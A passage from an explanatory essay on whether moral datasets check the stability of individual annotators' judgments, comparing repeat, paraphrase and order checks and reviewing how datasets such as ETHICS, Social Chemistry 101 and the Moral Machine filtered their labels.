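# Repeated annotation and counterbalanced paraphrases as stability filters in moral datasets

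## Why ask the same person the same moral question twice

A moral dataset is a collection of moral questions and people's answers to them. The questions may be about invented dilemmas, everyday conduct, which of two patients should get a kidney, or whether an online comment is hateful. Psychologists use these datasets to study how people judge, and AI developers use them to train and test systems that have to deal with moral matters. Researchers call each question an item and each person who answers an annotator. Usually, an annotator sees each item only once, in one wording.

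Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that asking someone a moral question once is enough only if they would give the same answer on another day with nothing relevant changed, and nobody knows how often people do.

Political scientists found decades ago that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe interviews with the same people six months apart in which only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, on questions where about 30% would have matched by chance. In 1964, Philip Converse had attributed such results to people who have no real opinion but politely pick an option anyway, giving answers the literature calls non-attitudes. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, disagree. Across 53 surveys, mostly about policies and candidates, they found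 that an average of 23% of respondents contradicted themselves when asked the same two-option question twice, usually moments apart. They attribute much of this to randomness in human choice that remains even when people know what they want and the question is good.

The dispute affects whether to delete changed answers when cleaning a dataset. If Converse was right, a changed answer comes from someone who has no view, and deleting it loses no information. If Jenke and King are right, many of the deleted answers come from people who do have a view but express it with some noise.

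### One dilemma, asked again in four ways

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) includes a dilemma in which a visitor to a chemical plant sees poisonous gas leaking into a room where five workers will not get out in time. She can push a switch that sends the gas into a smaller room, where it will kill one worker. Should she push it? An annotator might say yes.

The easiest check is to show the same text again later in the same sitting, with other items in between. A different answer suggests guessing, a misclick or poor attention, because little else can have changed. But an annotator who remembers saying yes can say it again without thinking about the workers. Jenke and King think this danger is smaller than it looks, and cite a study of 9,472 respondents in which nobody mentioned seeing a repeated question. However, those questions asked people to choose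 between two profiles of random attributes, which are hard to remember individually. Jenke and King found that many plainer questions also work if enough filler separates the repeats, but a story about gas and a switch is much easier to remember.

When a question is repeated days or weeks later, people remember the first session less well, and their answers can also reflect whatever has changed since, such as mood, tiredness, a conversation or a change of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also changed the characters' names between sessions so that fewer people would recognise the story. But some people drop out during the delay, and if those with erratic answers leave first, the rest look more consistent than the original group. Others may have a good reason to answer differently because of something that happened between sessions.

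Researchers have not settled how long to wait before asking again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on language processing and found intervals ranging from a single session to a year. Fifteen of the 56 papers they reviewed gave too little information to work out the interval. This omission is serious because consistency fell as the interval grew in the two papers that varied it.

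Repeating a question word for word, however often and at whatever interval, will not expose an annotator who responds to the wording instead of the case. Suppose one version of a dilemma says that flipping a switch will kill one worker and another says that it will save five. Someone who always says no to "kill" and yes to "save" will look consistent unless a researcher shows them both versions. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online literature review, describes a similar experiment with a runaway trolley, in which people's answers shifted with the wording. It is hard, though, to write a paraphrase that changes only the wording. The same review cites research in which apparently equivalent wordings changed people's estimates of the probabilities in a story. An annotator who changes a verdict for that reason has answered a different question, so it would be a mistake to mark them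 as unstable.

The fourth check changes order or position. The researcher lists "no" above "yes", or moves the gas dilemma from before another dilemma to after it. An annotator who always clicks the top button will pass every exact repeat and every paraphrase, so only swapping the answers will reveal the habit. Reordering the dilemmas shows whether one affects judgments of the next. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, this happens mainly with marginal cases, and an earlier dilemma seems more likely to make people stricter than more lenient.

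This check differs from ordinary counterbalancing, in which half the annotators see "yes" first and the other half see "no" first. Counterbalancing cancels the effect of position in the average, but it doesn't show whether any one person's answer depends on the order. Testing that requires showing the same person both orders.

Researchers often combine checks. Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly showed people the same pair of kidney patients, but switched the patients left to right and shuffled the rows of information. These changes disguise the repetition well, but when someone changes their answer, the cause could be the new layout or the passage of time. Researchers could separate the two only by also including exact repeats.

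Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, similarly use a different check for each fault. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's ratings of their replies.) They repeat questions across sessions to look for non-attitudes, reword them to look for preferences that people form on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, and randomise order to look for satisficing, the habit of taking the first passable answer.

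They also note that consistency checks cannot detect a misreading that an annotator makes every time, such as always reading "helpful" as "informative". In the gas case, an annotator might always take "should she?" to mean "would the law let her?". Jenke and King make a related point about bias. Adding the word "baby" to a question on abortion may change many answers, but it doesn't change the measured instability if the word appears both times the question is asked.

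### Reporting a check and filtering on it

After collecting a second set of answers, a research team can publish a consistency figure and keep all the data, or it can remove the annotators who did badly, particular items, or the particular labels on which people reversed themselves. If the team only publishes a figure, every unstable answer stays in the dataset. Papers tend to give "quality control" as the reason for collecting repeats, which leaves open whether the team removed anything.

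Few papers report how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that did in an archive of more than 80,000, a share below 0.07%. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that many papers in the archive have no use for such a figure, but 56 is still a tiny number.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes a typical way to exclude annotators, which is to test everyone on a sample, remove those who are inconsistent, and assume the rest will be consistent on the remaining data. This requires little extra work because only the sample needs repeated annotation. However, it also discards the removed annotators' consistent answers, and if inconsistent annotators tend to hold different views from consistent ones, removing them changes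 the dataset's overall judgments.

Removing items that people answer inconsistently tends to remove the hard ones, because people waver most on cases that feel like close calls. Those cases may be why someone built the dataset. Removing single labels does the least damage, but it requires the same person to judge the same item again. One repeat is also a weak test, since someone who chooses at random between two options will match their first answer half the time.

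There is also a case for keeping unstable answers but giving them less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss an annotator who picks option A in 75% of contexts. This can reflect a real but weak preference, and they accept that training a model on it is defensible. They would exclude or down-weight answers from people who have no preference, but a reversal alone doesn't identify these people, because annotators with weak preferences also reverse their answers.

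Filtering for stability differs from the more familiar practice of keeping only items on which different people agree. Amidei borrows three terms from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff: stability for an annotator's consistency with themselves, reproducibility for agreement between annotators, and accuracy for closeness to a given standard. If half the annotators always say yes to the gas dilemma and the other half always say no, every label is stable, but an agreement filter still deletes the item. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading that pattern as a genuine difference of perspective, and low agreement both within and between annotators as a sign of ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. The idea is sensible, but their own small experiment failed to confirm it.

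### Four measures on one small table

In an invented example, one annotator rates ten dilemmas twice, two weeks apart, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should not") to 7 ("definitely should"). Ratings of 5 and above count as yes, and ratings of 3 and below count as no.

| Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
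| Second rating | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The annotator changes their verdict only on dilemmas 7 and 8. *Raw percentage agreement* is the share of items that get the same verdict both times, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Some of those matches would turn up by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

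where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. Statisticians devised kappa for two raters, and here the two raters are one person on two dates. The annotator said yes to seven dilemmas and no to three on each occasion, so Pe = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. The annotator achieved about half of the agreement that chance had left available.

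Kappa can fall sharply while raw agreement stays the same. If an annotator says yes to nine out of ten dilemmas each time, but the single no falls on a different dilemma, raw agreement is again 80%. However, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is now 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Datasets full of cases with an obvious answer are prone to this problem. Abercrombie and colleagues nevertheless put the raw percentage first, because researchers who never measure consistency are in effect assuming that it is 100%, and the percentage tests that assumption directly.

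*Test-retest correlation* works on the ratings themselves and measures how closely the second set rises and falls with the first:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the first and second ratings of each dilemma, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, both 4.8 in the table. The numerator is 32.6 and the denominator is 39.6, so r = 0.82. Psychologists often treat anything above 0.70 as adequate, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call only a convention. They also count reversals, because a high correlation can hide them. If an annotator's first ratings all lay between 3 and 7 and every one dropped by two points, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though every 5 had become a 3 and moved to the other side of the scale.

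*Response stability* suits items that come round many times. Boerstler and colleagues define it for each item as

response stability = times the person gave their own most frequent answer / times they saw the item

Someone who chooses the same patient in 8 presentations out of 10 scores 80%. With two options, the score cannot go below 50%. Each dilemma in the invented table came up twice. Eight of them score 100% and two score 50%, so the average is 90%.

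The same twenty ratings have now produced 80%, 0.52, 0.82 and 90%, so "90% stable" in one paper and "80% agreement" in another could describe identical behaviour.

Response stability has a further trap. It depends on how often the item appears. Imagine an annotator who flips a coin. Asked twice, they match themselves half the time and score 100%, and they fail to match half the time and score 50%. The average is 75%, from someone who has told us nothing. For any even number of presentations n, the coin-flipper's average is

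1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n presentations. That gives 69% for four presentations, 66% for six, 62% for ten and 59% for twenty. The differences matter when comparing real studies. Boerstler and colleagues showed their repeated items up to ten times in one study and up to twenty in the other. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used the same measure with six to ten presentations for the people they analysed. The score for pure guessing is different in each.

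Reversal rates avoid this, because someone who answers by coin flip reverses in half of all pairs of askings, however many times they are asked. With two askings, average stability is 100% minus half the reversal rate, so Jenke and King's 23% reversal rate corresponds to a stability of 88.5%. Over many askings, a person who has an independent 90% chance of giving their usual answer each time will contradict themselves in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

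### Why a changed verdict is a problem

People change their answers to the same moral question. Why should that count against a moral judgment, when nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next?

The philosopher John Rawls gave one answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by working back from the judgments that reasonable people already make. He worked only from what he called considered judgments, which must meet seven conditions. For instance, the judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain. The sixth condition is stability, so if competent judges decide similar cases "one way one day, and another the next", none of those judgments counts. Rawls's reason is that it seems unreasonable to trust a judgment when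 competent people disagree about it.

Rawls's condition requires a judgment to be stable across judges as well as across days, so a case on which a third of them say yes, a third say no and a third cannot decide fails it too. His condition therefore supports an agreement filter as well as a stability filter. He also excluded hypothetical cases and preferred cases that were not especially difficult, which would rule out the gas dilemma and a large part of what moral datasets contain. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on the moral question-answering model Delphi, appeals to his later method of reflective equilibrium, but as a reason to pool the judgments of many people.

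Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue more directly that two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If a person says on Monday that the visitor should push the switch and a week later that she should not, at least one answer is wrong. Without an independent way to tell which, neither deserves trust. This is like a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that there is no second person whose competence could be questioned.

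The argument assumes that moral verdicts can be correct. Someone who rejects that can still accept another of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's points: if people change their answers for no reason, a single answer is poor evidence of any lasting value they hold. That alone is a problem for a dataset meant to record people's values. But prejudices can be stable too, so getting the same label ten times doesn't show that it is correct or that it reflects a value the person holds.

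A changed answer is not always a defect, because people sometimes change their minds after thinking about the question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept this, and so does Rawls, whose competent judge is always willing to reconsider given new evidence and reasons. Rawls gives the example of people who blame someone for a trait he could not have changed by choosing. When they are reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they often decide that their first judgment was mistaken. A repeat check would record a reversal there, even though the second answer would be better.

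Annotators may also get better at the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study in which people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation task, notes that if annotators agreed perfectly with their earlier labels, they could not have become more competent.

The answers alone do not show which kind of change has taken place. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Their choices would look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that distinguishing the two requires collecting people's reasons too.

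The reply is stronger against some checks than others. Moving the "yes" button gives nobody a reason to think differently about gas and workers, and neither does a faithful paraphrase. Answering other items for a few minutes might, if one of them suggests a telling comparison, but usually won't. Over two weeks, people could easily find a reason. A team that deletes labels because people reversed themselves after two weeks will delete some of its most thoughtful answers, unless it also asks why they changed or asks a third time to see whether the new answer lasts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did both in their experiment and found little sign that most of the changes were based on reasons.

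## How the best-known moral datasets checked their labels

The best-known moral datasets check their labels by comparing the judgments of different annotators. Typically, three to five people each judge an item once, and the dataset uses the majority verdict, drops items that split the group, or publishes the split. The papers do not report asking any annotator the same question twice to see whether the verdict held, or testing annotators with paraphrases. A few datasets also shuffle the order of items or options, which guards against order effects but does not test whether an annotator's verdict is stable.

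*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, to test whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had workers write and label 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday life, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgments from these two datasets and others. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built Scruples from 32,000 stories on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

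Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used the Moral Machine website to collect about 40 million choices about who should die when a driverless car cannot avoid a crash. Annotators for the two moral foundations corpora interpreted text more than they made moral judgments. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), trained students marked which moral concerns 16,123 Reddit comments express. Hoover and colleagues (2020) had done much the same with 35,108 tweets.

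Five newer datasets show whether practice has changed. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) follows the ETHICS method and contains 78,000 Japanese examples. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) collects Indonesians' answers to 1,834 dilemmas drawn from local news. The other three are mainly for testing models. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents high-stakes dilemmas seen through a character's values, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) contains fables whose moral the reader must pick, and *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) uses 100 everyday dilemmas to detect demographic bias.

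In the table, "none reported" means that the builders mention no such check. They may still have run one.

| Dataset | People per item | Same person asked twice | Paraphrases shown to annotators | Order or position randomised for annotators | What the builders removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Three, five or seven, depending on the part; Reddit voters for long items | None reported | None reported | Yes, where workers ranked scenarios | Items with too little agreement |
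| Social Chemistry 101 | Usually one; 50 for a set of 400 rules | None reported | None reported; guidelines told writers to avoid them | None reported | Workers who failed the vetting |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | As in its sources | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Scruples | About 20 Reddit commenters per story; five workers per pair of actions | None reported | None reported | None reported | Unusable posts, but not contested ones |
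| Moral Machine | Varies, because a program generates the scenarios | None reported | None reported | Yes, both | Countries with under 100 respondents, from national comparisons |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | At least three | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Three to five | None reported | None reported | None reported | 22 of 27 trained annotators, before the main work |
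| JETHICS | Three or four checkers | None reported | None reported | None reported | Items on which checkers split |
| Pancasila-Dilemmas | Five | None reported | None reported | None reported | 241 questions that proofreaders rejected |
| CLASH | Three | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MORABLES | Two | None reported | None reported | None reported | Faulty morals or options in 152 fables, replaced |
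| Moral Safety in LLMs | Three | Yes, but with new information the second time | None reported | None reported | Dilemmas that did not survive adaptation |

### An ETHICS item from writing to filter

In one ETHICS item, a volunteer at a homeless shelter has stopped giving extra food to a woman called Jenny. It is reasonable to stop because Jenny has found a job and rented a flat, but not because she has told the volunteer that she is pregnant.

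A paid online worker wrote the opening and then several endings, some reasonable and some not. The versions share nearly every word, and the few words that differ change the right answer, so the dataset has a built-in wording check that is the reverse of a paraphrase check. It catches an annotator or model that reacts to "homeless shelter" without reading further, but not one that would judge the same reason differently if the writer had put it more kindly.

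Other workers then labelled the item, and the builders kept it only if enough of them agreed. Some parts of the dataset required agreement from four out of five workers, some required it from all three, and one part relied on seven workers. For long items, the builders instead used posts from the same Reddit forum as Scruples, where readers had already voted on who was in the wrong. They took only posts on which at least 95% of the votes went one way.

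In the part on utilitarianism, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the builders randomised the order in which the scenarios appeared. They also had people in India relabel some of the items. Because this put the question to different people, it tests whether labels agree between countries, but not whether asking again within either country would produce the same labels.

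If two of the five workers who checked the Jenny item had called the pregnancy a fair reason to stop, the item would have been removed. Nobody would have known whether those two held an unusual view about scarce food or had misread a sentence. The easiest way to find out is to have the same two people judge the item again.

Takeshita and Rzepka used a softer version of this filter and published agreement for each part of their dataset, which shows that the filter worked differently across the parts. A Japanese worker wrote a request, such as asking someone to wash their hands, along with several replies, and labeled each reply. The reply "But there is no washroom", for example, counts as a good excuse. Three or four other workers then judged whether the label suited the example. Takeshita and Rzepka followed the majority and dropped examples that split the checkers. If a split means a tie,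 however, three checkers answering yes or no cannot produce one.

Takeshita and Rzepka report a kappa of 0.78 for duties that come with a role and 0.74 for commonsense morality, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism, where workers had to say which of two situations brings more happiness. They attribute the low figure to people's different ideas of well-being, and argue that quality did not suffer because they had excluded the examples with significant disagreement. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 93% of a sample of the surviving utilitarian labels, which no model could do if the labels were mostly luck. Without that result, their argument would be hard to accept, since filtering near-random votes leaves the ones that agreed by chance. The low kappa may partly reflect how the statistic is calculated, because it can be low when nearly every answer is the same. Checkers who saw a proposed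 label and mostly approved it would produce high raw agreement and a low kappa.

Checkers who are shown a label may also defer to it, so confirming it is a weaker test than labelling from scratch. Neither method shows whether the first annotator would give the same answer again.

### Rules that nobody wanted twice

Forbes and colleagues told workers to avoid paraphrases when writing several rules for one situation. If the situation was about someone who never takes out the trash, a worker could not write both that avoiding assigned chores is irresponsible and that it's bad not to do the chores one is supposed to do. The guidelines also ruled out inversions, such as adding that doing one's chores is responsible. Forbes and colleagues thought these pairs were not worth collecting at scale, which makes sense for a catalogue of norms. But such pairs would show whether a worker's label depends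 on the norm or its phrasing.

Even so, only about 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique, because different situations can prompt the same short rule. Just 137 workers produced the 365,000 sets of labels, an average of more than 2,600 each, so some of them very probably labelled the same sentence twice, months apart, without noticing. Anyone with the worker identifiers could find those cases and calculate intra-annotator agreement. The result would overstate the workers' overall consistency, because rules that occur to many people tend to be obvious ones. A similar search is possible in the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings, which contain near-identical prompts.

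The meaning of a reversal in Social Chemistry would also depend on the label. When workers judged an action on a scale from very bad to very good, they had to record what the rule's author meant, even if they disagreed. A reversal there is a reading error, so a stability filter on these "moral judgments" would mostly remove careless readers. For another label, workers guessed what share of people would probably agree with the rule. They reported their own experience for only a few labels, such as how much cultural pressure they feel for or against an action.

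Most of the quality control consisted of screening and monitoring workers. They first passed a paid test with a quiz on every guideline, then wrote rules for a small number of situations. The team reviewed all of these rules by hand before the workers joined the main group, and spot-checked every batch of the main group's work. Most rules have labels from only one worker, but 400 rules, 100 from each of the four sources of situations, have labels from 50 workers each. Forbes and colleagues used this set to study how answers vary with background, and found that women and people in more urban areas tended to expect wider agreement with a judgment. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later reused the same 400 rules. These are the best-labelled items in the dataset, but they also contain no planned repeats.

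The Norm Bank's compilers took judgments from their sources as they stood, including any the sources had not checked. A verdict that one worker gave once in Social Chemistry therefore became part of Delphi's training data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* tests the trained model on many versions of a question. For example, Delphi labels mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. These tests change the facts of the case, as the Jenny endings do, and they test the model rather than the annotators who supplied its labels.

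In Scruples, each story comes with verdicts from about 20 commenters on average. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi kept the contested stories and asked models to predict how opinion divides, which avoids the main drawback of an agreement filter. However, an even split could mean two firm camps or 20 people with no strong view, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes the two. Scruples also includes 10,000 pairs of actions, and five workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical.

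### Thirteen crashes on the Moral Machine

A visitor to the Moral Machine sees two pictures of the same accident, one where the car stays in its lane and one where it swerves. Different characters die in each, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The session ends after 13 accidents, and visitors can then answer some questions about themselves.

A program assembles the accidents partly at random from 20 kinds of character, including children, doctors, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Of the 13 scenarios, two are devoted to each of six comparisons: men with women, younger with older people, fitter with less fit people, higher with lower social status, humans with animals, and larger with smaller groups. In the scenarios on group size, one side has the same characters as the other plus at least one more. The thirteenth scenario has no set comparison. The program also varies whether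 the car must swerve to save a given group, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It randomizes the order of the scenarios and which outcome appears on the left.

Awad and colleagues then calculate how much each feature matters. The effect of age is roughly the share of cases in which visitors spared the younger characters minus the share in which they spared the older ones. The other features vary at random, so their effects cancel out.

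They did check for order effects. They compared estimates from scenarios at different points in the session, and from left and right positions on the screen, and found that the averages held up. They call the first of these a test of "stability". But it concerns the stability of an average across thousands of strangers, so it says little about any one of them. Consider three invented crowds who face a choice between a child and an old man:

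- In the first, 90% of people always save the child and 10% always save the old man.
- In the second, everyone saves the child nine times out of ten.
- In the third, 80% always save the child and 20% click on whatever is on the left.

All three crowds save the child 90% of the time, including the third, whose left-clickers save the child half the time because the sides are random. If everyone faced the same choice again with the sides redrawn, nobody in the first crowd would change whom they save. In the second crowd 18% would, and in the third 10% would, which is half of the left-clickers. The Moral Machine's average would be the same for all three crowds, however many people took part.

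Randomising the sides stops the left-clickers from favouring the child or the old man, but they still pull the result towards 50%. Without them, the third crowd would save the child every time.

The two scenarios on age don't repeat the same question, because the characters, the legality of the crossing and the need to swerve can all differ between them. Someone who saves a child in one and an old man in the other may be deciding by who is crossing legally.

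In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people answer that a self-driving car should treat lives equally, and a large majority did. The Moral Machine always makes visitors choose one group or the other, and its results seem to show that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray conclude that much of this apparent preference for inequality came from the format of the question.

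Defenders of the original format can point out that a car about to hit somebody can't give everyone an equal outcome and can only follow an equal procedure, such as ignoring who the people are. The forced choice may still show which way people lean when equal treatment isn't an option. But that is a much weaker finding than one about what people want cars to do, and carmakers or regulators would need to know which of the two they had.

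Adding an option changes the question, so this isn't a paraphrase check, and someone who answered differently in the two formats would not have contradicted themselves. Repeating the original question would have exposed only part of the problem. A visitor who values both lives equally might click at random, and would reverse half the time when asked again. Another visitor who also values them equally might pick the child every time because the site requires an answer, and would pass every repeat.

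### Trained annotators on social media

The research groups that built the moral foundations corpora knew their annotators. Trager and colleagues started with 27 undergraduate research assistants, gave them two months of lectures, discussion and practice, and kept the five best for the main work. At least three of the five read each comment and marked whether it expressed concerns such as care, loyalty or purity. They also recorded how confident they were, which few other dataset builders ask annotators to do.

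Trager and colleagues argue that training annotators to match each other can artificially inflate agreement and suppress the natural variety in how people read moral language. They therefore told annotators to be consistent without setting aside their own beliefs to agree with others. Yet they chose the five finalists partly for their agreement with the rest of the group. A student who consistently saw purity concerns in comments where nobody else did would have been at a disadvantage. Intra-annotator agreement would have suited their aim better, because it measures how consistently each annotator labels the same comments, regardless of how others label them.

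The rule for combining labels gives single annotators a lot of influence. A category counts as present if at least half of the annotators marked it. Thousands of comments had four annotators, so a two-two tie on those counts as a yes. If one of the two who said yes had said no on another day, the published label would have been different.

### Closer to a repeat, but not there

The newest datasets have moved towards recording disagreement, and they show models far more variation than they show people. One of them, by Shafiei and colleagues, comes close to a repeat check. Three annotators decided each of its 100 dilemmas from the text alone, then decided it again after reading the consequences of each option. The aim was to compare a quick answer with an informed one, so a changed answer could mean either that the consequences mattered or that the annotator was wavering. Repeating a few dilemmas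 without the extra information would have shown how much wavering to expect.

Yu, Leng and colleagues (2024) also sent some items back to their original annotators when building *CMoralEval*, a set of 30,388 Chinese moral questions. They returned an item if a second annotator found a problem and at least one expert agreed. They included feedback on what was wrong, so the second attempt was a correction, not a test of whether the annotator would give the same answer again.

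High agreement can also come from a task that requires little moral judgment. Lee and colleagues collected 345 dilemmas from websites. For each one, GPT-4o drafted 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, and human reviewers refined them. Three students who did not know the intended answers said what Character A would find acceptable. Their average kappa was 0.985, close to perfect agreement. But if a description says that Character A puts honesty above everything, the student only has to notice this. The high kappa shows that the descriptions are clear, and repeating the annotation would probably have given a similar result. It doesn't measure how firmly the students would judge the dilemmas for themselves.

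Supryadi and colleagues collected their own answers from people. They divided their questions into 37 sets of about 50 and recruited 185 Indonesians, five per set. Each question has four possible actions and no correct answer. Two proofreaders had already removed 241 badly written questions, but nobody removed a question because respondents disagreed about it. Agreement was low, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.19 depending on the value at stake. Supryadi and colleagues say this is expected with subjective questions, and they score each model by the share of the five people who chose the same action as it did.

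The published scores imply that the most popular action on a question attracted about 62% of the five answers on average. If all five people had picked among the four actions at random, the figure would still have been about 50%, because with so few people some action always gets more than an even share. The answers clearly contain more than noise, but noise rather than real difference of opinion could still explain much of the spread. Repeating five questions in each set of 50 would have given some idea of how much.

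These datasets mostly use reworded and reordered questions to test models rather than annotators. Marcuzzo and colleagues had two people independently choose the right moral for each of 709 fables. They then gave models versions with swapped characters, irrelevant sentences or a true-or-false format, and shuffled the options. The best models contradicted their own answers about 20% of the time when the format changed. Nobody reports what the five human annotators would have scored on the same test, so it is hard to say how bad 20% is. Yu and colleagues also varied their questions to test models. They turned each template into four questions, partly by moving to the third person and by asking for the least appropriate action rather than the most. MoralChoice, another set of moral questions for language models, likewise rewords and reorders its items to test the models.

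### What agreement between people can vouch for

An agreement filter is not useless as a guide to stability. Suppose that whenever an annotator sees a given item, they say yes with some fixed probability p, which may differ from person to person. Write p̄ for the average of p across people and Var(p) for its variance. Two different people then give the same answer with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)². One person asked twice gives the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², and averaging that over everyone gives

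agreement with oneself = agreement with others + 2 × Var(p)

The variance can't be negative, so on average people agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. If 95% of a large crowd says yes, two randomly chosen members agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and members must agree with themselves at least that often on average. The Reddit posts in ETHICS should therefore be fairly stable items, although voters could read and follow earlier comments, which makes a crowd look more certain than its members are.

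Agreement guarantees less when there are few annotators. If five annotators each label an item by flipping a coin, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time, so that share of such items would pass a four-out-of-five filter. If the votes must also match the label the writer proposed, 19% would pass. A filter that requires all three of three annotators to agree would pass 25%, or 12.5% if they must also match the writer's label.

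Coin-flipping is an extreme case. More realistically, every annotator might lean the same way on an item and say yes 80% of the time. About 74% of such items would pass the four-out-of-five filter, even though each annotator, if asked again, would contradict their first answer 32% of the time. Dataset builders might be happy to keep these items because the lean is genuine, but they would be wrong to describe the labels as settled.

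The formula also assumes that p is constant, but p can change with the wording. If the word "kill" leads every annotator to answer no, they will all agree, and an agreement filter will pass the item. Adding annotators won't help, because they all read the same text. Nor will it correct for a fixed order of options, or for the lack of a third option like the one Bigman and Gray added to the Moral Machine.

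Low agreement between people is even harder to interpret. In the formula, agreement with others sets the minimum for agreement with oneself, but the maximum is always 100%. The Indonesian annotators agreed with each other only slightly, so they might have been almost perfectly consistent with themselves, or only a little more consistent with themselves than with each other.

Workers can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reworks ETHICS items to collect reasons as well as verdicts, and separates agreement on the label from agreement on the reasons. Five workers might all say that the volunteer was wrong to cut Jenny's food, one because pregnant women need more of it and another because the volunteer had made a kind of promise. The filter would record five identical votes, but a new detail about the promise might change only the second worker's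 answer.

### Why builders ask more people instead

Dataset builders rarely explain why they left out repeats, so we have to guess their reasons from what they did. The obvious reason is cost. A second label from the same worker costs about as much as a first label from a new worker, who also adds a new opinion. With a fixed budget and a quarter of a million rules to label, as in Social Chemistry, most people would choose the wider coverage. Cost explains why nobody repeats every label, but it is a weaker reason to skip repeats entirely, because a small random sample is enough to estimate how often annotators contradict themselves.

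Another likely reason is that many annotators are anonymous, so researchers could not have asked them again two weeks later. The Moral Machine's visitors came from more than 200 countries and territories and left after a few rounds, and Reddit voters never agreed to take part in research. The Moral Machine could still have repeated one of the 13 accidents at the end of the session with the sides swapped. Some visitors would have recognised it, but the repeat would have identified those who always click on the left.

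In other cases the builders knew who their annotators were. Forbes and colleagues sent feedback to their 137 workers with every batch of data. Trager and colleagues had five students label thousands of comments each, and could have mixed in a few hundred that the students had already labeled. The kidney-allocation studies brought people back for repeated sessions over two weeks and gave them the same choices again.

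The best reason for not checking each worker's consistency is that many dataset builders want the verdict of a group. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* is about widely shared judgments, and the Moral Machine is about what whole populations prefer. It doesn't much matter whether a particular worker wavers, because the average can still be precise if there are enough workers and they don't all waver in the same direction.

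This argument is strong for the Moral Machine, which had millions of visitors, and reasonable for the 400 Social Chemistry rules that have 50 workers each. It is weak for the typical item in the table, which has labels from only three to five people. It fails for the rest of Social Chemistry, and for the part of the Norm Bank that came from it, because most of those labels come from one worker who answered once.

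## Trolley-type dilemmas judged three times, a week apart

Nobody knows how many of the Social Chemistry labels given by a single worker would have been the same a week later. The best evidence on the stability of moral verdicts about single cases comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who gave the same people six dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between sessions.

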